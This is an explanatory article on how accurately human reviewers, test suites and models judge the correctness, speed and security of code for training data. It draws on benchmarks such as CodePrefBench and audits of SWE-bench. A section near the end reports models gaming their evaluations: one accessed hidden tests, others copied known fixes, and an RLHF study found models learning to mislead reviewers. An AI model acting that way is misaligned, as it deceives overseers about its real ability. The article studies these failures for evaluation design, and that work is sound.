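Reading speeds show roughly how much code a reviewer can cover, but designers of labelling schemes also need to know how often reviewers pick the better sample. In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured this for correctness, speed and security in the experiment where developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair. They used CodePrefBench, a benchmark they built to test both people and models. It includes 1,219 known-answer pairs, in which a test, measurement or tool had already established the better sample.

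### How the researchers built the pairs

| Quality | Pairs | Better sample | Worse sample | What settled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 660 | A person's solution | A model's solution that failed a test | Running the code on many inputs |
| Speed | 352 | The faster of two correct solutions | The slower one | Counting the processor instructions that each executes |
| Security | 207 | GPT-4o's repair of the vulnerable code | Python code with a vulnerability | A static analyser |

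The correctness pairs come from EvalPlus, a collection of short programming exercises with unusually thorough tests. EvalPlus adds many test inputs to two older sets of exercises. *EffiPair* (2026), which uses some of the same exercises, reports an average of 3.9 inputs per exercise for the original tests and 285 for the expanded ones.

The speed pairs come from EvalPerf, a set of 121 exercises whose inputs are demanding enough to expose slow code. EvalPerf ranks several solutions to each exercise by speed, and Liu and colleagues took pairs at intervals of three places in the ranking.

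For security, they started with 351 Python vulnerabilities that analysers had detected. They asked GPT-4o to repair each one and ran the analysers again, which left 207 pairs. GPT-4o also rewrote the requests, because the originals described the vulnerable code. For example, one original asked for a "SHA1 hash", an outdated way of fingerprinting data, so a sample that used a safer method appeared to ignore the request.

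Eighteen software developers compared pairs of code samples. Two thirds had a computer science degree, 95% had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers removed comments from the code and balanced the order of the samples. They told the developers which quality to judge and let them call the two samples equal.

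CodePrefBench has another 145 pairs that record only which sample developers would rather use. The researchers began with 309 exercises for this part and kept the pairs on which the three annotators' preferences did not conflict. These pairs have no known answer, so they can't show whether a reviewer is right.

### Undoing the half marks

The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on speed and 59.7% on security. These scores are hard to compare because an undecided pair counts as half right:

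score = share right + (share undecided / 2)

Liu and colleagues also report the second term, which is half the share that the developers left undecided. It was 9.4 points for correctness, 5.3 for speed and 37.0 for security. Subtracting it from the score gives the share they got right. For security, the score was 59.7, so the developers got 59.7 − 37.0 = 22.7% right, left 74.0% undecided and got the remaining 3.3% wrong.

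| Quality | Reported score | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right when they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 93% |
| Speed | 74.9% | 69.6% | 19.8% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 3.3% | 74.0% | 87% |

The half mark is a reasonable estimate of how developers would score if they had to choose and tossed a coin whenever they saw no difference. But it makes 59.7% look like a modest ability to judge security, when the developers reached no decision on 153 of the 207 pairs. They picked the safer sample in about 47 and the vulnerable one in about 7. Half marks also lower the paper's headline range for unsolved tasks, which is 15.1% to 40.3% with them and 24.5% to 77.3% without.

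Developers mostly failed at security by missing the difference between the two programs, and at speed by choosing the wrong one. They picked the slower program in about 70 of 352 pairs, but the incorrect program in only about 38 of 660.

Undecided security comparisons and wrong choices about speed need different remedies. If reviewers can answer "equal", the designer can see which security pairs they could not decide and send those to a tool or a specialist. Without that option, their votes on these pairs enter the dataset as ordinary preferences. Wrong choices about speed are harder to catch because they can't be distinguished from correct ones until someone measures the code.

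The developers' confidence would not have revealed the errors either. They reported very high confidence in 31.8% of correctness judgments, 19.2% of security judgments and 11.3% of speed judgments, and high confidence in all the rest. They were very confident about security more often than about speed, although they scored much lower on security. Someone who sees no difference between two samples can be quite confident that they are equal.

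The two kinds of failure can overlap, since a reviewer can miss the difference that matters and still choose a sample. One exercise asked for a function that counts certain lower-case letters in a string. All three developers overlooked the words "lower-case" and chose the wrong sample, probably because it was simpler, as Liu and colleagues suggest. On another correctness pair, the developers couldn't tell the samples apart because they hadn't considered an input of zero, the same oversight that hides the bug in `last_items`.

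One of the security pairs has a clearer wrong choice. Both samples look up a running program by its number. One uses Python's `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the system's command interpreter, so an attacker can run a command by entering it in place of the number. The other uses `subprocess.run`, which here treats the attacker's input as plain text. All three developers preferred the `os.popen` version.

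Judging took longer for speed and security (about 9 minutes per developer) than for correctness (6.8 minutes). The slowest 1% of judgments took more than 26 minutes, even after the researchers removed the longest outliers. Three developers judged each pair, for a total of 23.4 minutes of work per pair, which Liu and colleagues price at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. At that rate, the 1,219 known-answer pairs would take 475 hours and cost about $7,400. Experienced developers earn far more than the minimum wage, so a real project would probably cost more.

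### How the design affects the results

Several features of the experiment made the task easier than ordinary preference labelling. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and told the developers which quality to look at. In ordinary preference data, both samples may be correct or both may be faulty, and one may be faster while the other is safer. The samples were also self-contained, so the developers didn't have to understand a larger project.

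Developers could also run the code. They noted that they could check correctness by testing it by hand, but that speed and security were hard to assess without specialist knowledge. The 84.9% therefore reflects nearly seven minutes of reading and some testing. A reviewer who only reads the code, or has much less time, will probably do worse.

The scores are also majority verdicts, while many labelling schemes collect a single vote per pair. If each reviewer has to choose, is right with probability p and makes mistakes independently of the others, then a majority of three is right with this probability:

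p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Under these assumptions, a majority of three reviewers would be right 84.9% of the time if each reviewer is right about 75% of the time, and 74.9% of the time if each is right about 67% of the time. The real gain from using three reviewers instead of one is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as all three did with the lower-case letters.

The correctness pairs have a different weakness because people wrote all the correct samples and models wrote all the wrong ones. A reviewer could in principle score well by recognising a person's code, without finding any bug. Reviewers could also score worse if models' code looks more polished and attracts undeserved votes. Pairs in which a model wrote both samples would remove this problem and be closer to the data that companies collect.

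For security, the known answer depends on the analyser's accuracy. Paul and colleagues point out that such tools mostly look for predefined patterns in the text and miss vulnerabilities that depend on the surrounding program or on what happens when it runs. A developer who called two samples equal may have overlooked the line that the analyser flagged, but may also have judged it harmless in context or seen another weakness in both samples. Some of the 153 undecided judgments may therefore be defensible, but it seems unlikely that most are, since the pairs included differences as plain as `os.popen` against `subprocess.run`.

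### Why speed is hard to judge by reading

The time a program takes depends on how its work grows with the size of the input and on how long each step takes. Either can decide which of two programs is faster. Suppose a user asks for the items in list `a` that also occur in list `b`:

```python
def common_list(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in b]

def common_set(a, b):
    seen = set(b)
    return [x for x in a if x in seen]
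```

The two functions look nearly the same, but `x in b` and `x in seen` work differently. Python searches a list by comparing `x` with each item in turn until it finds a match or reaches the end. It searches a set by calculating from `x` where the item should be stored and looking there, which takes about the same time however large the set is.

Suppose both lists have n items and nothing in common. For illustration, let a comparison take 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), adding an item to a set or looking one up take 25, and creating an empty set take 200. The list version makes n comparisons for each of n items, while the set version adds n items and then looks up n items:

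time for `common_list` = 10n²

time for `common_set` = 200 + 50n

| Items in each list | `common_list` | `common_set` |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 nanoseconds | 450 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 1,000 nanoseconds | 700 nanoseconds |
| 1,000 | 10 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 1 second | 0.5 milliseconds |

With these operation times, the list version is faster up to seven items. At 10,000 items, the set version is about 2,000 times faster. Doubling the input quadruples the list version's time but only about doubles the set version's, so on a faster or slower computer the set version would still overtake the list version, though at a different input size.

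A little knowledge can also lead a reviewer to the wrong choice. Consider a third version:

```python
def common_rebuilt(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in set(b)]
```

This version is slower than the plain list version because Python builds the set again for every item in `a`. With 10,000 items, it takes about 2.5 seconds. It looks like a neat way to get the speed of a set in one line, so a reviewer who has learned that sets are fast may pick it with some confidence.

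The case studies of speed by Liu and colleagues cover mistakes made by models, not developers, but they show what a reader has to know to judge speed. In one pair, the number of steps grew in proportion to the input for one sample and with the input's square root for the other. For an input of one million, the first sample takes a million steps and the second takes a thousand. One model did not account for this difference and chose the slower sample because it was straightforward.

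In another pair, both samples went through a string once, so their running time grew at the same rate with the string's length. One used a Python loop, and the other called Python's built-in `str.count`, which runs as compiled C code and uses a well-optimised search method. The call was much faster, but the sample's text doesn't show why.

In a third pair, which searched a list for duplicates, one sample made wasteful copies of the list but stopped as soon as it found a duplicate. This made it faster when a duplicate came early, so the right answer depended on the input. Some of the developers' wrong choices may likewise have been right for the inputs they had in mind. Someone who imagines a list of five items has good reason to prefer `common_list`, but would be marked wrong if the benchmark used 10,000.

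Reviewers also need different knowledge for different libraries. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on writing data-science code, and the models that wrote the fastest code for one library did not write the fastest code for others. If the same is true of people, a reviewer who judges plain Python well may still misjudge code that uses an unfamiliar library.

### What measurement can settle

A profiler records what a program uses while it runs, such as time, memory or processor instructions. It can show which of two programs is faster on a given input and machine without relying on a reviewer's opinion. But someone has to choose the input, and a poor choice can make the result useless.

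On many everyday programming exercises, fast and slow solutions take nearly the same time to run. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) built a speed ranking of coding models, starting with 1,973 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. It required a typical solution to take at least 10 milliseconds and a slow one to take at least 10 milliseconds longer than a fast one. Only 886 problems passed these and a few other checks. For many of the rest, differences between programs were smaller than the random variation in the measurements, so labeling one as faster would mean little.

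Rua and colleagues also had to match the amount of work to the machine. Programs in C++, their fastest language, had to run for about a second so that their energy use would stand out from the noise, while Python programs still had to finish within the time limit. On one task, the typical Python program took about 51 times as long as the typical C++ one. They therefore compare programs only when they solve the same problem in the same language, and they recalibrate when the machine changes.

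Instruction counts, which EvalPerf uses, avoid some of this trouble. Another program using the processor can delay the code under test, but it barely changes the number of instructions the code executes. But instructions don't all take the same time, and waiting for memory, a disk or a network can take a lot of time while adding few instructions. Counts therefore suit short functions that mostly calculate, while elapsed time is the better measure for a program that spends its time fetching web pages.

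Noise can also mislead someone picking the fastest of several programs, because the winner may simply have had a lucky run. *EffiPair* therefore chooses the winner from one set of measurements and reports its speed from another. Anyone building preference pairs could likewise measure both programs again and drop the pair if the order changes.

Correctness tests must come before speed measurements. A version of `common_list` that always returned an empty list would be the fastest, and it would give the right answer in the example above, where the lists share nothing. Rua and colleagues measure only programs that have passed a correctness check.

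Memory use has to be measured separately from speed, since faster code may use more memory. In Python's standard version, copying 10,000 numbers from a list into a set takes about half a megabyte of extra memory. Liu and colleagues did not ask their developers to judge memory use, so their scores don't show whether people can judge it. Rua and colleagues record each program's peak memory and energy use along with its running time.

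Measured speed can also serve directly as a training signal. *RLPF* (2026) compared several rewards for training a coding model and tested the resulting models on 306 tasks. With a reward for correctness alone, the model solved 50% of the tasks, and 63.4% of its correct programs beat a speed baseline. With a reward for running time alone, it solved 37.9% of the tasks, but 83.6% of its correct programs beat the baseline. With the paper's own method, which rewards both, it solved about 50% of the tasks, and roughly 85% of its correct programs beat the baseline.

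Measurement matters more as models improve, because the remaining differences are harder to see. Twelve of the 13 models that Rua and colleagues tested solved more than 90% of the LeetCode problems. On average, correct programs from the slowest model took 1.6 times as long to run as those from the fastest, GPT-6 Astra. A reader who knows about sets can spot a 2,000-fold difference in speed, but few people could reliably spot a 1.6-fold one.

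Profiling doesn't show how much a difference in speed matters. If the lists will never have more than five items, the 200 nanoseconds that `common_list` saves are unlikely to matter, and a reviewer may sensibly choose the more readable version.

### How models judged the same qualities

In 2024, the developers judged correctness better than any model, but the best models judged speed and security better than the developers. The highest model score on correctness was 68.9%, from Llama-3.1-405B. Mistral Large 2 scored 81.2% on speed and 99.5% on security. The near-perfect security score suggests that the differences could be recognised by reading the code, given knowledge of the relevant patterns, so the developers were probably limited more by not knowing those patterns than by a lack of time.

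The correctness result is an outdated guide to what models can do. *JURIST* (2026) tested newer models on a related task, picking one of four candidate programs by comparing them in pairs. Choosing at random would give a correct program for 76.0% of the problems, and a perfect judge would reach 87.0%, because the other problems had no correct candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.3% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.5%. Sonnet achieved about 94% of the possible improvement over chance, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. No developers judged these programs, so the result doesn't measure how far ahead of people the models are.

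Reward models have improved less evenly. Paul and colleagues tested them on 212 speed pairs from EvalPerf and 173 of CodePrefBench's security pairs. No existing model scored above 74.5% on speed, which is close to the developers' score on similar pairs. On security, existing models scored between 23% and 86%. Some of the lowest scores came from models that write out a rating, which is often too coarse to separate two samples. The largest model Paul and colleagues trained scored 86.3% on speed and 96.0% on security.

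What a reward model learns depends heavily on which code quality its labels describe. Paul and colleagues trained one version of a smaller model only on correctness pairs and another only on speed pairs. On a wider set of speed comparisons, the version trained on correctness chose the faster program 58.8% of the time, and the version trained on speed did so 82.7% of the time.

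## Judging correctness by reading, running and testing

The developers who scored 84.9% on correctness could read the samples and run them, so their score doesn't show how much each helped. Reviewers can gather three levels of evidence about correctness. They can read the code and work out what it will do, run it by hand on a few inputs and look at the results, or run a test suite, which is a prepared set of inputs with automatic checks on the results.

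A higher level does not always reveal more, as an example from McAleese and colleagues illustrates. A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. This answer is correct:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A small change plants a bug:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The second version creates a single empty list and repeats it n times. When n is 3, both versions print `[[], [], []]`. But if the user adds a name to the first inner list, the name appears in all three lists in the faulty version. A reader who knows how Python repeats lists can spot this in seconds, whereas someone who runs both versions and compares the output will conclude that they do the same thing.

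### What experienced readers miss

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs like this one to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. Contractors added the bugs to answers that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

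Other contractors from the same pool, which OpenAI also used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the altered answers. They had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and consult manuals. Even with about 50 minutes per answer, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. The paper shows the detection rates in a chart but gives no figure for the contractors.

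The models led even though the test used bugs that a model had missed, which should have put them at a disadvantage. But they also reported more bugs that did not exist, and a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug. The result also doesn't show whether the models can give a sound overall verdict, since it only covers finding bugs.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance. The contractors wrote short reviews, with fewer comments than they made with a model's help. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also hard to find. Writing short reviews may matter less in a side-by-side comparison, where finding one serious bug can be enough to decide which code is better, but missing knowledge matters just as much.

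The researchers also tried a task much closer to a side-by-side comparison. They took difficult programming contest problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and criticisms from an early model critic did not help significantly. By generating enough solutions, the researchers could always find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. Votes on the output of strong models may therefore be unreliable, because those models' remaining errors tend to be in harder problems.

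A second reviewer who reads an answer in the same way as the first may miss many of the same errors. CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", and whenever it reported a problem, a contractor checked the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and most of the tasks did not involve code.

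The answers in this 2024 study were short, usually a single block of Python. OpenAI has since written that it designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that the model was not suitable for practical use. It now thinks its code-reviewing models need to be able to run code and see the whole repository. Human reviewers of long answers probably need the same access.

### What a few hand-made tests add

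Running code helps reviewers only as far as they choose inputs that would expose errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python experience to judge whether programs written by a model correctly solved difficult algorithm problems. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They still misjudged 31.3% of the programs.

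In a pilot study, participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers or long strings. The benchmark had about 34 tests per problem. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest of those tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all of them (0.49). The verdicts of two students judging the same program had a correlation of 0.63, so the two simplest tests predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

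Training a model to win reviewers' approval in brief comparisons can lead them to accept more of its wrong programs without making more of its programs correct.

### What a visible run reveals

To check the votes on BigCodeArena, where people see both programs run, Zhuo and colleagues randomly picked 470 sessions and asked two programmers with more than five years' experience to judge them again. They did not know how the original users had voted, and they had to run all the code, try it out carefully and vote within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%.

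Ordinary voters agreed with the two experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, which was 83.2% of the time. Where people disagreed, both programs often worked but handled inputs or error messages differently, and the choice depended on taste.

This is good evidence that the votes reflect what people can see in a run, but it doesn't show that the winning programs were correct. The experts used the same method as the voters, so they would tend to overlook the same hidden faults. Voters also tried most programs only briefly, interacting for 30 seconds or less in 72% of the 5,557 sessions for which Zhuo and colleagues analysed clicks and typing. One user who had asked for an event planner picked a date, entered a time and a video link, typed a placeholder name and checked that the event appeared. That is a sensible first check, but it would not show what happens when two events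 overlap.

Whether a short run exposes a fault depends on what the fault does to the screen:

| Fault | What the reviewer sees in a short run |
|---|---|
| The program crashes on starting | An error message |
| A button does nothing | No response to a click |
| An app loses its saved events when the page reloads | A working app, until someone reloads it |
| `last_items` returns the whole list for a count of zero | Correct lists, until someone enters zero |
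| The faulty `n_lists` repeats a single list | Empty lists, as expected |
| A loan calculator converts the yearly interest rate wrongly | A believable monthly payment |

The loan calculator is the hardest case, because the wrong result is on the screen from the start, but few reviewers could tell it is wrong without calculating the payment separately. On a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 6% a year, with a twelfth of that rate charged each month, the correct monthly payment is $1,199. A program that instead treats 6% as the total growth over a year, including compounding, shows $1,179.

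Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and made a similar distinction between bugs that stop a program and logic bugs, which let it run normally but give the wrong output. They cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors easy to diagnose but had difficulty with misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and overlooked edge cases. Running the code therefore catches many of the faults that were already easiest to find.

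Experiments with model judges also suggest that how much running code helps depends on the task. Zhuo and colleagues asked models to predict people's votes, with and without the programs' output and screenshots. With them, the accuracy of the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall. It rose from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams, where the picture is the whole result, but only from 61.6% to 65.8% on websites, perhaps because a screenshot of the opening page doesn't show what happens when someone clicks. A few models became less accurate when given the output and screenshots. These figures measure agreement with voters, not whether the votes were right.

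### How a test suite becomes a reward

A test suite can train a coding model without votes or a reward model. The coding model writes several programs for the same request, and a computer runs each one against the tests. The usual rule is all or nothing:

reward = 1 if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise

This reward replaces the reward model's score. A developer could instead make the reward the share of tests passed, but then a program that handles only the easy cases would get most of the reward.

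For changes to an existing project, a test suite has to check that the change fixes the problem and that it doesn't break anything else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, does this. It uses real problems that programmers reported and later fixed in open-source Python projects. Some of its tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch changes that break something else. The model is given the problem report and the code but not the tests, and its change must pass both sets.

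A test suite can check thousands of programs overnight, and unlike reviewers' votes, its results aren't affected by fatigue or tidy names. But a pass means only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs in the suite.

### How thin suites pass wrong code

Suppose someone writes these tests for the request that produced `last_items` and `last`:

| Input list | Count | Expected result | `last_items` | `last` |
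|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7, 9] | 1 | [9] | Passes | Passes |
| [4, 7, 9] | 2 | [7, 9] | Passes | Passes |
| [4, 7, 9] | 5 | [4, 7, 9] | Passes | Passes |
| [] | 0 | [] | Passes | Passes |

Both functions earn a reward of 1, although `last_items` is wrong. The suite looks careful because it includes a count larger than the list, an empty list and a count of zero. It also executes every line of both functions, so a tool that measures test coverage would report 100%. The last test misses the fault because its list is empty, so returning the whole list gives the correct result. Testing [4, 7, 9] with a count of zero would expose the fault, since `last_items` would return all three numbers instead of an empty list.

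More tests make such an escape less likely. If a program is wrong on a share f of all inputs and the suite contains n inputs chosen at random, the wrong program passes with this probability:

(1 − f)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes four random tests 96% of the time, 34 tests 71% of the time and 285 tests 6% of the time. These test counts roughly match those of the original exercises behind EvalPlus, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used, and of the expanded EvalPlus suites. A good tester does better than random testing by trying zero, empty lists and other unusual inputs.

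More inputs don't help if the tests check the wrong thing. A suite could call the faulty `n_lists` with every number from 0 to 10,000 and compare each result with the right number of empty lists, and the function would pass every time. To catch the bug, a test has to change one inner list and check that the others are still empty. Thinking of this test requires the same knowledge of Python that a reader would need to see the bug in the code.

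### Tests that are themselves wrong

Tests can also fail correct programs. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and released 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 (59.4%). This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, but the 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

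The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details missing from the request. One request was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the request. A program that did the job with a different function name failed before the tests checked its behavior.

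In another 18.8%, the tests required functionality that the request didn't mention. In one case, the original change had fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The request described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed.

OpenAI's audit gives little evidence about tests that accept wrong code, because it began with problems that a model often failed. OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), looked for both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged and judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). The engineers identified insufficient tests, which can let incomplete fixes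 pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only months earlier.

Developers use these benchmarks to measure models, but training tasks built from project histories in the same way would probably have similar faults. Programmers write the tests in those histories to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, correct programs that use a different name get a reward of zero, and training favours models that guess the name. Training also rewards unfinished work when the tests check too little.

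A designer should therefore have people review the tests as well as the code. One careful round may not be enough, since three experts had approved each of the SWE-bench Verified problems that later turned out to be faulty. OpenAI's second audit could also examine many attempts by strong models, which the original reviewers didn't have. When several apparently sound programs fail the same test, reviewers should check the test again.

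### Models that game their tests

A model rewarded for passing tests may find ways to pass them without solving the task. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, reports that Z.ai saw this while training GLM-5.2, which learned to access tests that should have stayed hidden. Z.ai added a filter of fixed rules and a model judge to suppress the behaviour, but according to Vaughan it still occurred on the unmodified SWE-Bench Pro.

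Benchmarks built from old bugs are especially easy to exploit because the solutions already exist. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit in which Cursor, a code editor company, found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the known fix instead of working one out. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions.

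Models can also remember solutions from their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its engineers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an option named `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from a later version of the software.

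When a model copies a known fix, the test result is a poor measure of its skill, but the code may still be correct, and labeling it correct would then be accurate. A program that passes only because it was fitted to the tests, for example by storing the expected answers, is a worse problem. It will fail on other inputs, so labeling it correct is wrong too. Keeping some tests out of training helps expose such programs, because a program that solves the problem should also pass those tests.

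### When a vote on correctness still adds information

Many requests that people send to coding models come without tests. To write tests for a markdown editor with dark mode, someone would first have to decide what counts as working. But a reviewer who tries two editors can report within a minute that one of them doesn't switch to dark mode. The reviewer's vote is useful evidence about faults that show up in a short run, but it doesn't prove that the rest works.

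Votes can also settle what an ambiguous request means. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicate names from a list. One program treats "Ann" and "ann" as the same name, and the other keeps both. Whoever writes the tests would have to choose one reading, and might choose wrongly. The user knows which result they wanted, so their vote provides information that tests can't. A paid annotator who did not write the request can only guess, and should be able to mark it as ambiguous.

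A reviewer's vote can separate two programs that earn the same reward. If both fail, an all-or-nothing test suite gives both zero, even if one mishandles a single rare input and the other does not start. A reviewer who runs them will easily see which is closer to working. If both pass, the reviewer may notice a case that the tests left out, or may prefer one for reasons other than correctness. Code that passes its tests can still need work before it is ready to use. METR (2025) estimated an average of 26 minutes of work for an AI agent's changes that had passed all the human-written tests.

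When a suite and a reviewer disagree about a pair, the more reliable of the two deserves more weight. Suppose the suite picks the correct program 95% of the time, the reviewer does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. These are the odds that the suite is right when they disagree:

(95 / 5) / (75 / 25) = 19 / 3, or about 6.3 to 1

The suite's choice is then correct 86% of the time. If the suite picks the correct program only 70% of the time, the odds that it is right in a disagreement fall to about 0.8 to 1, so the reviewer is slightly more likely to be right. The errors may not be independent, because a reviewer and a test author can both forget to consider zero as an input. Even so, checking disagreements is a good way to find faulty tests.

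A vote is much more useful if the reviewer also records what they tried. "The second program is better" applies only to that pair, but anyone can run the code to check a report that "the first program returns the whole list when I ask for zero items." The designer can then turn that report into a test for every later answer to the same request.

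## Judging security

A reviewer can find the bug in `last_items` by trying a count of zero, but most security faults appear only with an input that no ordinary user would enter. Suppose someone asks for a function that looks up an employee's payslips in a database. One model writes this:

```python
def find_payslips(db, employee_id):
    query = "SELECT * FROM payslips WHERE employee = '" + employee_id + "'"
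    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

For employee 17, the function sends the database the command `SELECT * FROM payslips WHERE employee = '17'`. But an attacker can enter `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID. The first apostrophe closes the quotation, so the command now selects every payslip whose employee is blank or for which 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns everyone's payslips. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after SQL, the language the command is written in.

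Another model sends the ID separately, so it can't become part of the command:

```python
def find_payslips(db, employee_id):
    query = "SELECT * FROM payslips WHERE employee = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (employee_id,)).fetchall()
```

Both functions return the same payslips for every ordinary ID, and both are short and clear. A developer surveyed in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) said that some vulnerabilities are easy to overlook because "the code actually does not look 'bad'".

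### Lack of attention and lack of knowledge

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers miss such faults because they aren't looking for them or because they don't know about them. They asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. The participants, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years, did not know that the study was about security.

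Eighty of the participants reviewed a change containing an SQL injection much like the one above. The other 66 reviewed a change that used a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number would give that user an unfair benefit. In a holiday system, for example, a request for −5 days of leave might add five days to the balance. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

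| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity in the first review, but the counts in its table give 21%. The paper describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds. The share of reviewers who found it was about three times as high.

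Reviewers who found the SQL injection fault after the warning already knew enough to find it, but had not been looking for it. Several said so, including one who had been "looking mainly for good programming practices". The warning helped much less with the unchecked quantity. Reviewers can recognise SQL injection because it appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic, but they have to think of the attack with a negative number themselves.

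The experiment doesn't separate the two causes perfectly. The second review gave people more time as well as a warning, and those who never found the unchecked quantity blamed inattention more often than lack of knowledge. Eight of them had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

The researchers had planted that bug to check that people were taking the task seriously, and 76 of the 146 found it. Finding the bug did not reliably predict whether someone also found the vulnerability. A reviewer who does well on correctness may therefore still be a poor judge of security.

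Reviewers miss some vulnerabilities even when looking for them. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the number of problems a reviewer reports is a poor measure of their skill.

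### What a reminder and a checklist add

In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave the reminder at the start. They asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. When the database reports an error, the code writes users' personal data to a log file. It also protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four sets of instructions:

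| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log fault | Found the MD5 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, using a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but its count is 28 of 41.)

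Telling reviewers to look for security issues made a large difference. The checklists added no reliable improvement, although both included items that pointed to the two faults. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the checklists. But the participants' comments suggest why checklists may not help much. One reviewer who had a checklist still thought MD5 "was a good choice", and asking whether the code protects passwords well does little to help someone who already believes it does. Two security engineers who tried the task during its preparation found both faults.

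Few developers seem to think about security without a reminder. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 developers what they focus on when they review code, only 9 mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. When the survey then asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. Braz and Bacchelli also interviewed ten developers, seven of whom assumed that another team or another part of the system would take care of security. A designer therefore can't rely on annotators to report accurately whether they checked for security.

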